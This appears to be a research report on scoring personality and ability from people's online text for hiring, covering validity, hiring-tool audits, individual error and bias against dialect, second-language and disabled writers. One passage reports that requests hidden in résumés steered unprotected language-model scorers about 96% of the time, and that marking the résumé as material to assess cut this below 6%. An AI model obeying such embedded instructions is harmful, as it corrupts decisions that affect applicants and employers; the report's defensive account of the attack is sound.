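*Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for zero-shot scoring of personality. Seven commercial language models scored the Big Five from transcripts from two samples, one of people saying whatever came to mind and one of people keeping daily video diaries. The average of the seven models' scores agreed best with people's own questionnaires. That agreement matched or exceeded published benchmarks, including how well friends' ratings agree with self-ratings and how well custom-trained models' scores do.

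The University of Michigan news release *Say what's on your mind* reports that the AI scores often matched self-ratings better than friends' or relatives' ratings do. It acknowledges that the study, which covered just over 160 people, collected no ratings from friends or family, so the comparison uses figures from studies of other people. The researchers had not tested whether accuracy varies by age, gender or race, which an employer would need to know before using the scores.

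In the diary sample, 108 people spent about a minute each day describing the most significant event of their day. Each person produced 15 entries of around 120 words, or about 1,800 words in total. Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, later scored the same diaries for psychiatric symptoms with six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models' averaged ratings correlated with people's own reports at 0.42 when comparing one person with another and at 0.28 for changes in the same person from day to day.

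Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5 mini interview transcripts from 518 people, averaging nearly 3,000 words each. Its zero-shot ratings barely correlated with Big Five questionnaire scores (between -0.09 and 0.16), and asking it to reason step by step first made little difference. On the same transcripts, a regression on embeddings reached correlations of 0.57 for conscientiousness and 0.53 for agreeableness, and a fine-tuned model reached 0.72 and 0.63.

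Zhu and colleagues suggest that their interviews were more constrained than the free narratives Wright and colleagues studied. Wright and colleagues probably also benefited from averaging seven models, and may have benefited from collecting entries over many days. A vendor can't assume that zero-shot scoring works on a new kind of text just because it worked on diaries.

The high figures for the trained models also call for caution. The 518 people came from five separate studies, of firefighters, multiple sclerosis patients, injured or traumatised adults, first-year students and community members, and the interviewers asked each group about its own circumstances. If the groups differed in average conscientiousness, a model could score well by recognising which group each person belonged to. Two training runs with identical settings also gave different correlations for extraversion, 0.39 and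 0.17, so an applicant's score could depend on which run's model the vendor kept.

### From texts written on request to posts

Essays and interview answers written on request have several advantages over online records as input to a model. Everyone answers the same question, so differences between texts mostly reflect differences between people. On social media, people choose their own subjects, so one person may post only about a sick parent and another about chess. Writers responding to a request usually make an effort, which brings their text closer to a test of what they can do. They also write alone and at some length, while a post may be a joke for friends, a quotation or a four-word caption. Everyone who takes part supplies a text, whereas many applicants have posted too little to score.

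The best evidence on posts concerns personality. Peters and Matz (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the Big Five traits of 1,000 myPersonality volunteers, who had each completed a 100-item questionnaire. The models received each person's 200 most recent Facebook status updates, about 3,400 words in total. Their ratings correlated with the questionnaires at 0.29 on average, ranging from 0.22 to 0.33. Trained models had averaged 0.34 in the pooled Facebook studies, so the chatbots achieved most of that accuracy without training data for the task.

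Newer models might do better than GPT-4 on the same posts, but the gain could be small. Wolfram got nearly the same accuracy from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 embeddings, and GPT-5 mini did badly in the interview study. If the posts contain little information about a trait, even a more capable model can't infer it accurately.

The best evidence on inferring cognitive ability from posts is still Smirnov's older work on Russian students' reading scores. Nobody appears to have repeated Wolfram's comparison with adults' posts and a full set of intelligence tests. A vendor could train its model on essays and apply it to posts, but it would have to show that the model is still accurate on posts.

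### When an AI assistant writes the text

All of these methods depend on the text reflecting its author, which is less certain now that people increasingly use AI tools to draft or polish what they publish.

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) measured how polishing by language models changes writing style. In one experiment, three language models polished Reddit stories and research abstracts that people had written before ChatGPT existed. The meaning stayed almost the same, but the texts became more alike, and the variance in writing complexity fell by 21% to 50% across datasets and models. When style varies less between writers, a model has less information to tell them apart. The polishing also amplified patterns associated with some groups of writers and suppressed others, which interferes with inferring traits from text.

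The same trend shows up in published writing. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the variance in writing complexity declined in Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts. The abstracts were already growing more alike before then, so language models explain only part of their decline in variance.

How much trait information AI rewriting removes is less clear. An earlier study, *Secret Keepers* (2024), found that texts predicted their writers' personality, empathy, moral values, gender, age and politics only slightly less well after language models had rewritten them. One likely reason is that rewriting changes style more than topic. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) supports this explanation for a different task, identifying who wrote a message. AI rewriting made the writers of personal messages much harder to identify, but it had far less effect where the topic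 revealed the writer. The rewritten text could also be hard to recognise as AI-assisted, so a vendor might not know which posts to discount.

The effect on an ability score would therefore depend on which features the model uses. An AI assistant removes the spelling mistakes that lowered scores in Smirnov's model but leaves the physics terms that raised them. Applicants who polish their posts would look more able than equally able applicants who don't, so the scores would partly measure access to writing tools and willingness to use them. Posts from before ChatGPT avoid this problem, but they are now at least four years old, so a 22-year-old applicant wrote them at 18 or younger.

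Employers have already seen a related signal weaken in job applications. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured how closely applications on an online labour platform matched the job advertised. Before language models, employers would pay considerably more for workers who tailored their applications, because tailoring took effort and suggested ability, but afterwards they would not. Galdin and Silbert then used an economic model to simulate the extreme case, in which written applications carried no information about ability. Workers in the top fifth for ability were hired 19% less often than before, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These percentages are simulated results, not observed changes in hiring.

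Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied what happened when Freelancer.com gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Letters became better tailored to the jobs, but the correlation between tailoring and being called back fell by 52%. Employers relied more on workers' past jobs, which the tool can't change.

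## What the score measures, and how wrong it can be for one person

A score can correlate with intelligence test results without measuring ability, because the model can use any feature that improves its predictions. Able people tend to stay in education longer, and schooling shapes vocabulary, spelling, friendships and tastes, all of which show up online. Age, family income, native language and hours spent online also affect the same records.

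Suppose a model picks up only how long people stayed in education. Its estimates correlate with years of schooling at 0.7, and schooling correlates with ability at 0.55. The estimates would then correlate with ability at about 0.39 (0.7 × 0.55), the same as predictions from Facebook Likes in 2013. The years of schooling listed on an application form would predict ability better, at 0.55, and are free. Among applicants with the same amount of schooling, the score would carry no information about ability.

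Models predict background facts such as gender and age more accurately than psychological traits. In *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media*, Gjurković (2025) collected 17 million Reddit comments from more than 10,000 users. Models trained on the comments identified users' gender correctly more than 90% of the time and predicted age with correlations of up to 0.7, but correlations for the Big Five personality traits were only 0.2 to 0.4. Part of the gap may come from the personality labels, which Gjurković took from test results that users had posted themselves. Gjurković also warns that models can mistake the effects of background for traits. For example, younger people use more slang and shorter sentences, which a model may misread as impulsiveness or low conscientiousness.

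In the extreme case, a score is unrelated to the trait it is named after. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) recounts a test by the journalist Hilke Schellmann, one of its authors. Schellmann found that software for automated phone interviews produced "English competency" scores even when the candidate spoke only German or Chinese.

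A score can also predict well and still be mistaken for a measure of something else. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the example of a model that uses people's education and work history to accurately predict how long they stay in a job. An employer may take a low score to mean the applicant lacks diligence or resilience, although the model measured neither.

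### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists assess construct validity largely by checking that a score agrees with other measures of the same trait (convergent validity) and doesn't agree too closely with measures of other things (discriminant validity). An ability score may correlate somewhat with schooling, because ability does, but it shouldn't correlate with schooling more than with ability. The imaginary model above fails this test because its score correlates at 0.7 with schooling and 0.39 with ability.

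Most research on inferred scores has tested only the first kind. *Psychometric and Validity Issues in Machine Learning Approaches to Personality Assessment* (Tay, Woo and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the evidence on personality scores from social media text. The scores' average correlations with questionnaires were between 0.21 and 0.29, according to the table reproduced in *Machine Learning Approach to Personality Assessment and Its Application to Personnel Selection* (Ock and An, 2021). Tay and colleagues also ask what counts as the "ground truth" for such a model, and whether differences in the trait cause the differences in the scores. A model trained on questionnaires learns to predict how people describe themselves, which is slightly different from how they are.

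Evidence on the second kind is scarcer and less encouraging. Ock and An describe a model that Park and colleagues built in 2015 from the Facebook posts of more than 66,000 people. Its predictions for each Big Five trait correlated with questionnaire scores at between 0.35 and 0.43. But the predicted traits also correlated with each other at 0.29 on average, compared with 0.19 for questionnaire scores. The model used the same words to predict several traits, so its scores for different traits partly measured the same thing.

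*Inferred vs traditional personality assessment* (Novikov, Mararitsa and Nozdrachev, 2021) reviewed 220 papers to examine whether inferred traits are the traits that questionnaires measure. Only 44 of the papers clearly kept the data for training, tuning and final testing separate. In the most credible of these, the best correlations with questionnaires ranged from 0.42 to 0.48, depending on the trait, well below the usual agreement between two questionnaires. Only one paper had examined discriminant validity, which is whether measures of different traits are distinct. In two other studies that published enough detail to check, the predicted traits overlapped more than the self-reported ones did, and in a third, two dimensions accounted for 72% of the variation in five predicted traits. Novikov and colleagues concluded that researchers cannot readily treat the predictions as estimates of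 the original traits.

These few figures on intelligence suggest that an "ability" score might be measuring apparent intelligence or verbal skill instead. Predictions from profile pictures correlated at 0.28 with people's test results but at 0.37 with strangers' judgments of how intelligent those people looked, probably because both relied on the same pictures. Models based on Russian social network data predicted vocabulary better than intelligence, at 0.41 against 0.27 from people's profiles and 0.53 against 0.39 from the pages they subscribed to. Both results fit the pattern in the British school essays, which predicted reading much better than non-verbal reasoning.

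Scores from language models can still reflect the wrong trait. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), traits inferred from a chat correlated with a questionnaire at between 0.38 and 0.58, which is better than most social media models achieve. But the chat scores for conscientiousness grouped with the scores for extraversion rather than with the questionnaire's scores for conscientiousness, so an employer using that tool to find careful workers might have selected talkative ones instead.

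### An audit of two hiring tools

Rhea and colleagues tested the reliability of the scores, a more basic requirement than validity, in two commercial products that infer personality from résumés and LinkedIn profiles, Humantic AI and Crystal. Humantic AI claimed accuracy of 80% to 100% and Crystal claimed 80%, but neither company explained how it had calculated its figure. Both products report DiSC, a scheme with four traits (dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness), and Humantic AI also reports the Big Five. The DiSC website does not recommend the scheme for screening job applicants.

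The auditors paid about $3,000 for ordinary subscriptions and ran the tools between November 2020 and September 2021. Ninety-four graduate students in technical subjects at New York University supplied résumés, LinkedIn profiles or Twitter accounts. The auditors then made versions of each person's material that differed, as far as possible, in one irrelevant respect, and correlated the scores. They set 0.90 as the minimum correlation, following a standard textbook on tests for decisions about individuals, and 0.95 as desirable. The table gives the correlations, which varied by trait.

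| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the résumé | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 or higher |
| LinkedIn link added to the résumé | not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| LinkedIn profile instead of résumé | 0.23 to 0.53 | -0.31 to 0.30 |
| Same résumé, scored a month later | identical | 0.96 or higher |
| LinkedIn profile, 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

Crystal roughly doubled two people's steadiness scores, from about 30 to about 60 out of 100, when it read a PDF instead of plain text. For two other people it did the reverse. Humantic AI handled file formats well, but a LinkedIn link changed its scores drastically because it took information from the linked profile. When the auditors submitted a page containing only an email address that Humantic AI had previously seen beside a LinkedIn link, it returned the scores of that LinkedIn profile. In one case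 it attached a participant's LinkedIn profile to the email address of someone the participant had listed as a reference.

These results come from a small group of similar participants, and the Humantic AI figures for source rest on the 27 people whose résumés didn't mention LinkedIn. Some comparisons had a four-month gap between runs. Both companies may have changed their software since 2021, and neither product claimed to measure cognitive ability. But a tool that ranks people differently depending on which of two documents it reads can't be measuring a lasting trait well from both. The employer could easily check stability without test scores by sending its vendor two versions of the same 50 applicants' documents and comparing the rankings before rejecting anyone.

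Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, gave four general-purpose language models 210 résumés for 14 kinds of job, with known differences in qualifications, and asked for verdicts in six formats. Numerical scores generally separated stronger from weaker candidates better than pass-or-fail decisions did. When a model compared two résumés, their order significantly affected which one it preferred. The models' stated reasons often failed to match their decisions, so an employer could not rely on the explanation to catch a bad score.

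Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, tested whether wording affects an AI system's recommendations on 540 invented interview answers. Each answer appeared in three versions, meant to contain the same substance in different styles. The system issued a recommendation only if all the equivalent versions led to the same one. In the final test, on 216 answers, this rule withheld 11 recommendations that the system would otherwise have made, ten of which agreed with the reference judgments. The experiment shows that caution has a drawback, but it can't show which decisions were right, because the references came from AI-assisted annotation and not from real hiring results.

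Alsayed also distinguishes evidence that someone lacks a skill from a lack of evidence either way. A vendor that gives applicants low scores because they post little, or fills in the missing data with an average, judges their ability from a lack of posts. Gjurković's scoring method avoids this by leaving a trait unrated when a person has written too little that is relevant to it.

### Decay, transfer and gaming

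Scores based on a lot of text can be fairly stable. Park and colleagues scored people's Facebook posts separately for each six-month period, using only people who had written at least 1,000 words in each. The scores for different periods correlated at 0.70 on average, about as strongly as repeated questionnaire scores do over similar intervals. The LinkedIn scores in the audit were mostly less stable over seven to ten months, perhaps because a profile is short and changes whenever its owner gets a new job. Adults' cognitive ability changes little in that time, so if an ability score changed as much, nearly all of the change would come from something other than ability.

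A model can go out of date even if the people it scores don't change. Liking "The Colbert Report" was one of the best signs of high intelligence in the 2013 study. The programme ended in 2014, when an applicant who is now 22 was about ten. A vendor still using that model would find fewer and fewer useful Likes in young applicants' records, and the Likes they do have may no longer mean what they meant when the researchers fitted the weights. The only remedy is to test new people regularly and refit the model, which costs money, and a buyer can't see whether the vendor has spent it.

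Models usually become less accurate when applied to a new kind of text. Novikov and colleagues describe a study that trained one model on Facebook texts and another on transcribed speech, then tested each on the other's texts. Accuracy in sorting people fell from 67% to 60% in one case and from 61% to 53% in the other. Another model, trained on forum posts that psychology students had rated, did worse on two new collections of text than guessing the average for everybody. Both the kind of text and the kind of personality label had changed, so it is unclear which caused the poor result. Smirnov's Russian model carried over from one social network to another, but this could be shown only with averages for whole universities.

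Applicants can also game the score, and this threat grows once they know about it. They have a reason to manage their online behaviour when the assessor is a prospective employer. This defeats the argument, reported by Ock and An, that online behaviour gives a less biased picture than questionnaires because people seldom manage it to impress an assessor. Wanting to solve a hard reasoning puzzle isn't enough to solve it, but anyone can Like "Science" or delete old posts about horoscopes. An applicant who knows the method can copy the online traces of able people with almost no effort, and the score then partly measures knowledge of the method.

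If the vendor uses a language model, applicants can try to instruct it directly. Roy and colleagues hid requests for a favourable decision inside résumés, and about 96% of them succeeded when the model had no protection. Clearly marking the résumé as material to assess, not instructions to follow, cut that to below 6%. A vendor that feeds posts to a language model faces the same attack. Other people can also affect an applicant's result. Rhea and colleagues changed the result for one of their own LinkedIn profiles by submitting a separate résumé containing the words "sneaky" and "adversarial", though they did not lower any real applicant's score.

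### The error for one applicant

Suppose the vendor has avoided all these problems and its score correlates with ability at 0.39. Applicants' ability averages 100 with a standard deviation of 15, as on the IQ scale, and both ability and score follow bell curves. One applicant scores one standard deviation above average, higher than about 84% of the pool.

If the score were perfect, this applicant's ability would be 115. With an imperfect score, the best estimate moves back towards the average in proportion to r:

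estimated ability = 100 + 0.39 × 15 = 105.85, or about 106

This correlation leaves about 85% of the variation in ability unexplained (1 − 0.39²). The standard deviation of ability among people who all have this score is therefore:

15 × √(1 − 0.39²) = 15 × 0.92 = 13.8

In a bell curve, 95% of cases lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the middle, which here is 27 points either way, so the applicant's ability is probably between 79 and 133. Without the score, the range would be 71 to 129. The score raises the middle of the range by 6 points and narrows the range by only 8%. There is still about a one in three chance that this applicant is below average.

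By the same method, 36% of people exactly at the cut-off for the top 20%, which is 0.84 standard deviations above the average score, are below average in ability. Among people who score two standard deviations above average, the share is still 20%. Across the whole top fifth it is about 28%, or 56 of the 200 people selected. Mistaken rejections are harder to see. The employer would select about 75 of the 200 most able applicants and reject the other 125 or so. A lottery would select 40 of them.

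The results depend heavily on r. The table shows them for three of the correlations reported so far, but nobody has shown that scores inferred from adults' posts can match the third.

| Evidence | r | Estimate and 95% range, one standard deviation above average on the score | Selected 200 who are below average in ability | Most able 200 who are selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled social media studies | 0.29 | 104 (76 to 132) | 67 | 65 |
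| Facebook Likes, 2013 | 0.39 | 106 (79 to 133) | 56 | 75 |
| School essays, age 11 | 0.75 | 111 (92 to 131) | 15 | 120 |

A vendor can hide this uncertainty without stating anything false. If it reports that the applicant is "in the 84th percentile", this is true of the score, but a recruiter will naturally think it describes the person's ability. A calibrated estimate of ability would be 106, or about the 65th percentile.

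### The same correlation across many people

A correlation of 0.39 is much more useful for estimating a group's average. If 100 people all scored one standard deviation above average, their average ability would be about 106, with a 95% range of roughly 103 to 109. Individual errors mostly cancel in an average, so the typical error falls from 13.8 points to about 1.4 (13.8 divided by the square root of 100). This is why Smirnov could rank universities from their students' posts. Averaging works this way only if the errors are independent. If a model underestimates everyone who writes in a second language, averaging more such people narrows the calculated range around an estimate that is still too low.

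An advertiser can use the same weak score well. If it shows an advertisement for a chess course to the top fifth, it doesn't matter much that 28% of them are below average in ability, because each mistake costs a fraction of a penny and nobody loses anything important. The employer also gains on average, since the 200 people it selects would have an average ability of about 108. But its errors mostly harm the 125 highly able people it rejects, who probably never find out.

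### The case for using it anyway

Every way of choosing employees makes mistakes, so the fair comparison is between the inferred score and the method the employer would otherwise use. An ordinary intelligence test with a reliability of 0.8 has a 95% range of about 13 points either side of its estimate. That is half as wide as the range for the inferred score, but still wide enough to misplace many people. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* notes that interviews and work samples need validation too. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cautions against treating the validity figures for traditional methods as fixed.

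The score looks best when compared with a recruiter's impression of applicants' profiles. *Validity of Social Media Assessments in Personnel Selection*, a systematic review, reports that about two in three recruiters say they screen candidates on social media. It found 12 studies of how well this works, with 536 raters and 2,019 people rated. Judgments by a single rater were mostly unreliable, although they agreed adequately with personality measures. A model that always gives the same profile the same score has an advantage over recruiters who would disagree with each other. It can also be audited, as Humantic AI and Crystal were, whereas few employers record what a recruiter thought of an applicant's photographs.

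If the employer used the score only to drop the bottom 20% of applicants and gave everyone else a proper test, then at r = 0.39 it would lose about 14 of its 200 most able applicants instead of 125. It would also save a fifth of the cost of testing everyone.

The case for using the score is much weaker when the alternative is a proper test or a structured interview, in which every applicant answers the same job-related questions. The score could still be worth having if it added information that those methods miss. Psychologists call this incremental validity, and Novikov and colleagues found no attempt to measure it in the 220 papers they reviewed.

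## How group differences enter the score

Group differences can enter an inferred ability score in three ways. Groups may differ in their average scores on the intelligence test that the vendor trained its model to predict. The model may rely on proxies, such as Likes that reveal a person's race or sex. Or it may give different scores to equally able people because their groups write or behave differently online. All three can affect the same score, and a gap between two groups' average scores doesn't show which is responsible.

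### Differences on the reference test

The developer fits and checks the model against the results of an ordinary test, called the reference test. If two groups have different average results on it, an accurate model will usually reproduce some of the difference. *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine Learning Measurement Bias* (Tay, Woo and colleagues, 2022) reserves the term "measurement bias" for a model that works differently for different groups, for example by giving different scores to people with the same test result, so it does not count a reproduced difference as bias. On personality questionnaires, women report more extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism than men on average. A model that reproduced those averages would be measuring correctly, but an employer who selected on the scores would still choose men and women at different rates.

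Average scores can differ greatly between groups. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, used 12,100 essays written in 2006 and 2007 for TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, with 1,100 essays from each of 11 first languages. Human raters had put 61% of the essays by German speakers in the top band and 17% of those by Japanese speakers. These figures cover only English writing scores on one test, and a model that imitated the raters well would show a similar gap.

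The reference test can also be biased. If it gives one group lower scores than another at the same level of the trait, a model fitted to it will copy the error, and comparing the model with the same test can't reveal it. Tay and colleagues recommend using tests that other researchers have already checked for such bias.

### Proxies, and how a weak score widens the gap

A model can use race and sex indirectly even when both are left out of its data. Facebook Likes predicted both far better than they predicted intelligence. When the groups in a training sample have different average test results, anything that reveals group membership makes the estimates slightly more accurate, so a regression tends to give it weight.

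The effect on the score can be calculated from d, the gap between two groups' average results on the reference test in standard deviations of the whole pool, and r, the correlation between the inferred score and the test. In this example, r is 0.39, the 2013 result for Likes, and d is a hypothetical 0.5, or 7.5 points on the IQ scale.

Suppose first that the score differs between the groups only because the trait does. Someone one standard deviation above average on the test will then be r standard deviations above average on the score, whichever group they belong to. A group that is d higher on the test is therefore higher on the score by:

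r × d = 0.39 × 0.5 = 0.195, or about 0.2

Now suppose that the features fully reveal each person's group and that the model is calibrated, so its estimates are right on average within each group. The gap between the groups' average estimates must then equal the gap on the test, 7.5 points. But the estimates vary less than the test results do. As with the applicant whose estimate was 106 and not 115, a calibrated model pulls its estimates towards the average, and their standard deviation is only r times that of the test, or 5.85 points. Measured against that smaller spread, the gap is:

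d ÷ r = 7.5 ÷ 5.85 = 1.28, or about 1.3

The employer ranks applicants against each other, so who reaches the top 20% depends on the gap between the groups relative to the spread of the scores. The groups are 0.5 standard deviations apart on the test and 1.3 apart on the inferred score. A weak predictor with access to group membership therefore separates the groups more than the test it is meant to predict, and the separation grows as the predictor gets weaker.

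| Correlation with the test (r) | Gap if only the trait matters (r × d) | Gap if calibrated, with group fully revealed (d ÷ r) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 0.15 | 1.72 |
| 0.39 | 0.20 | 1.28 |
| 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both formulas come from Darlington (1971). *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) summarises them in terms of correlations and notes that the formula for a calibrated score requires test results, scores and group membership to follow a joint bell curve, which is strictly impossible when there are only two groups. The derivation above avoids this condition by requiring calibration within each group directly. Real features usually reveal group membership only in part, so a well-fitted model will tend to produce a gap between the two that the formulas give.

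The gap is wide because much of a weak model's predictive power comes from differences between group averages. If the two groups are the same size, scoring everyone at their group's average test result would give a correlation of 0.25 with the test. In the example with r = 0.39, group averages account for about 41% of the variation that the score explains. Within either group, the score correlates with the test at only 0.31. The overall correlation does not show this, but an employer can ask its vendor for the correlation within each group.

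Two applicants with identical test results, one from each group, would receive estimates almost 7 points apart on average, which is more than one standard deviation of the estimates. The model is calibrated but still has measurement bias as Tay and colleagues define it.

The score gap can also persist when the two groups do equally well on the test, as they might if an employer's applicants all have the same degree. A model trained on the general public, where the groups' results differ, would still add points for features associated with one group and subtract them for features associated with the other. Tay and colleagues recommend matching the groups' test results in the training sample, so that inferring group membership does not improve the model's predictions.

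### When the same ability looks different online

A model can also go wrong because people in different groups use the internet differently. Tay and colleagues trace how this happens at each step between a trait and a score. Groups may use a platform for different purposes. LinkedIn, for example, has more older working users, whose profiles may reflect their working personality better than younger users' profiles do. Groups may express the same trait in different words. The software that turns behaviour into features may also work less well for some groups. Speech recognition, for example, makes more mistakes with dialects. If a second program then measures the emotional tone of the faulty transcript and a third infers personality from that tone, the errors accumulate.

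Less accurate scores can disadvantage a group even if its average score is correct. Suppose the employer's applicants come from two equally able groups of 500, and the vendor's calibrated estimates correlate with ability at 0.39 in the first group and 0.20 in the second. The less accurate estimates stay closer to the average, with a standard deviation of 3 points instead of 5.85, so fewer of them reach the top 20%. About 138 of the 200 people selected would come from the first group and 62 from the second.

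A developer can check for measurement bias by comparing the inferred scores of people from different groups who have the same test result. This check requires many people at each level of the test, and it may miss a substantial difference when groups are small.

### Dialect

The best-documented case of this bias concerns African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They paired 2,019 tweets in the dialect with translations into Standard American English, so that "I be so happy when I wake up" became "I am so happy when I wake up". They asked the models about the person who wrote each text, without mentioning race.

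The language models that Hofmann and colleagues tested associated African American English with less favourable traits and less prestigious jobs. All of them also judged its speakers to have lower IQs. When asked about African Americans directly, the same models gave much more positive answers, and those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were entirely positive. Larger models showed more hidden prejudice, and training with human feedback improved the direct answers without clearly changing the hidden associations. Tests with Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text indicated that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

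Newer models have shown the same pattern. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about 15 short personal introductions, written once in each dialect. The table shows how much less often the models said yes to the African American English version.

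| Judgment of the writer | Average gap, in percentage points | Models rating the dialect lower |
|---|---|---|
| Educated | 69 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | 31 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | 18 | 16 of 19 |

The test used only fifteen pairs of texts. Törnberg built the dialect versions from a list of grammatical features, so real posts may contain fewer of those features. Still, the results were consistent across models from nine developers, which is strong evidence that a vendor can't avoid the problem just by switching models.

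A second experiment by Törnberg changed only the names in a text. All 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with White names. Vendors commonly test for discrimination by swapping names on identical applications. A vendor that did so could conclude that its software favours Black applicants, without detecting that the software marks down those who write in African American English.

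How the employer uses the model also affects the size of the bias. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three models to rate the paired tweets on 12 traits, including intelligence. The gaps were larger when a model saw both versions together than when it saw them one at a time. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by about half. A vendor that ranks applicants by asking a model to compare them directly would therefore probably get more bias than one that scores each applicant separately.

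Attempts to remove the bias have had mixed results. Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned one model to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings. This reduced the gap for some traits, but the gap for intelligence grew in side-by-side comparisons. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) reports that asking models to reason step by step, which requires no fine-tuning, reduced the bias in Claude Haiku and Phi-4 Mini but increased it in Llama 3.2.

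Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, measured how strongly ten models associated adjectives with speakers of four varieties of English in the context of housing decisions. All ten linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin to more negative adjectives than Standard American English, and Pidgin fared worst overall. Nigerian Standard English did better than Standard American English when the speaker was a prospective tenant but worse when the speaker was a prospective neighbour or roommate. The researchers used a language model to write the Nigerian sentences, though two native speakers checked them. They measured the models' internal probabilities, not actual decisions.

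These studies apply most directly to vendors that ask a language model to rate applicants. A regression fitted to test results doesn't inherit a language model's stereotypes in the same way, but it can use dialect as a proxy for group membership, which has the consequences calculated above.

### Second-language writers

People writing in a second language present a similar problem, because a model may score limited fluency as limited ability. According to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), non-native writers of English tend to use a narrower vocabulary and simpler grammar. Wolfram's model of the British school essays used measures of these features, which worked for children who had nearly all grown up with English. For an engineer posting in a third language, the same measures would partly reflect how long the engineer had been learning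 it.

Gayed's study shows that group differences can remain after allowing for how well people write. A version of Google's Gemma model, fine-tuned to score essays from 0 to 5, gave higher scores to writers with European first languages than to writers with East Asian ones, even when human raters had placed their essays in the same band. The gap was 0.2 to 0.3 points, depending on the band. Among essays raters had placed in the lowest band, the model moved 52% of the European group's into a higher one, compared with 34% of the East Asian group's. The mix of languages in the training essays did not explain the difference.

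Gayed gives two possible explanations and can't decide between them. The bands are wide, so the European writers may really have been nearer the top of each one. Alternatively, or in addition, the model may have responded to sentence structure or typical errors that the scoring rules penalise less heavily.

In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to guess from American school students' essays whether the writers were native speakers, and separately to grade the essays. Its guesses were right 82% of the time on average, but always answering "native" would have been right about 90% of the time. It did more convincingly on a set of essays in which a quarter of the writers were non-native, where it was right 86% of the time and always answering "native" would have been right 75% of the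 time. Its grading errors for non-native students were larger when it had identified them correctly, although the two tasks ran in separate sessions. It showed little bias by gender.

By contrast, *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (2025) found that seven of the eight models it tested showed relatively little difference in essay-scoring errors between Asian and non-Asian writers, or between older and younger ones. For two of the five types of essay, however, several models showed differences of up to 5%. The study compared writers by race and age, so it doesn't show whether scoring errors differ for second-language writers.

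The bias also appears in Japanese. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026) found that six language models rated non-native Japanese writing lower than native writing, as did human raters. The penalty was largest for fluency but extended to judgments of the writer's status. A human reviewer may therefore share the model's bias and fail to notice it in the scores.

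### Disabled people

Disability can change the data a model relies on without changing the ability it is meant to measure. Smirnov's Russian model gave lower scores to posts with spelling mistakes, which would count against people with dyslexia. Models that use typing speed would give lower scores to people with a hand tremor, and models that count posts and friends would do the same to people whose illness keeps them offline.

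Overall accuracy figures can't reveal such errors if the group is small. Suppose 2% of the people in a vendor's validation sample have dyslexia and the model underestimates each of them by 10 IQ points. The overall correlation would fall only from 0.39 to 0.38, but about one in 200 of the people with dyslexia would reach the cut-off for the top 20%, instead of one in five.

Language models may also react to disability itself. In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) presented models with candidates who had identical qualifications and backgrounds. The models consistently favoured candidates who said they had no disability over those who disclosed one or declined to say. The study used explicit statements, so it doesn't show how a model would treat a post that merely mentions a wheelchair. A vendor collecting posts would have to test for this.

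### Three meanings of a fair score

Whether a gap between groups makes a score unfair depends on the definition of fairness, and three definitions are common. Equal selection rates require the employer to accept the same share of each group. Equal error rates require that able applicants have the same chance of rejection in every group, and that less able applicants have the same chance of acceptance. Calibration requires that people with the same score have the same average ability in every group.

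These usually can't all hold. For example, suppose 50 of 100 people in group A would pass an ability test, but only 30 of 100 in group B. The vendor's model labels each person "high" or "low", and the employer accepts everyone labelled high.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high | 75 | 25 |
| Of these, would pass the test | 45 (60%) | 15 (60%) |
| Labelled low | 25 | 75 |
| Of these, would pass the test | 5 (20%) | 15 (20%) |
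| Able people rejected | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Less able people accepted | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |

The labels are calibrated because, in both groups, people labelled "high" have a 60% chance of passing and people labelled "low" have a 20% chance. But an able person in group B is five times as likely to be rejected as one in group A, and the employer accepts three times as many people from group A as from group B.

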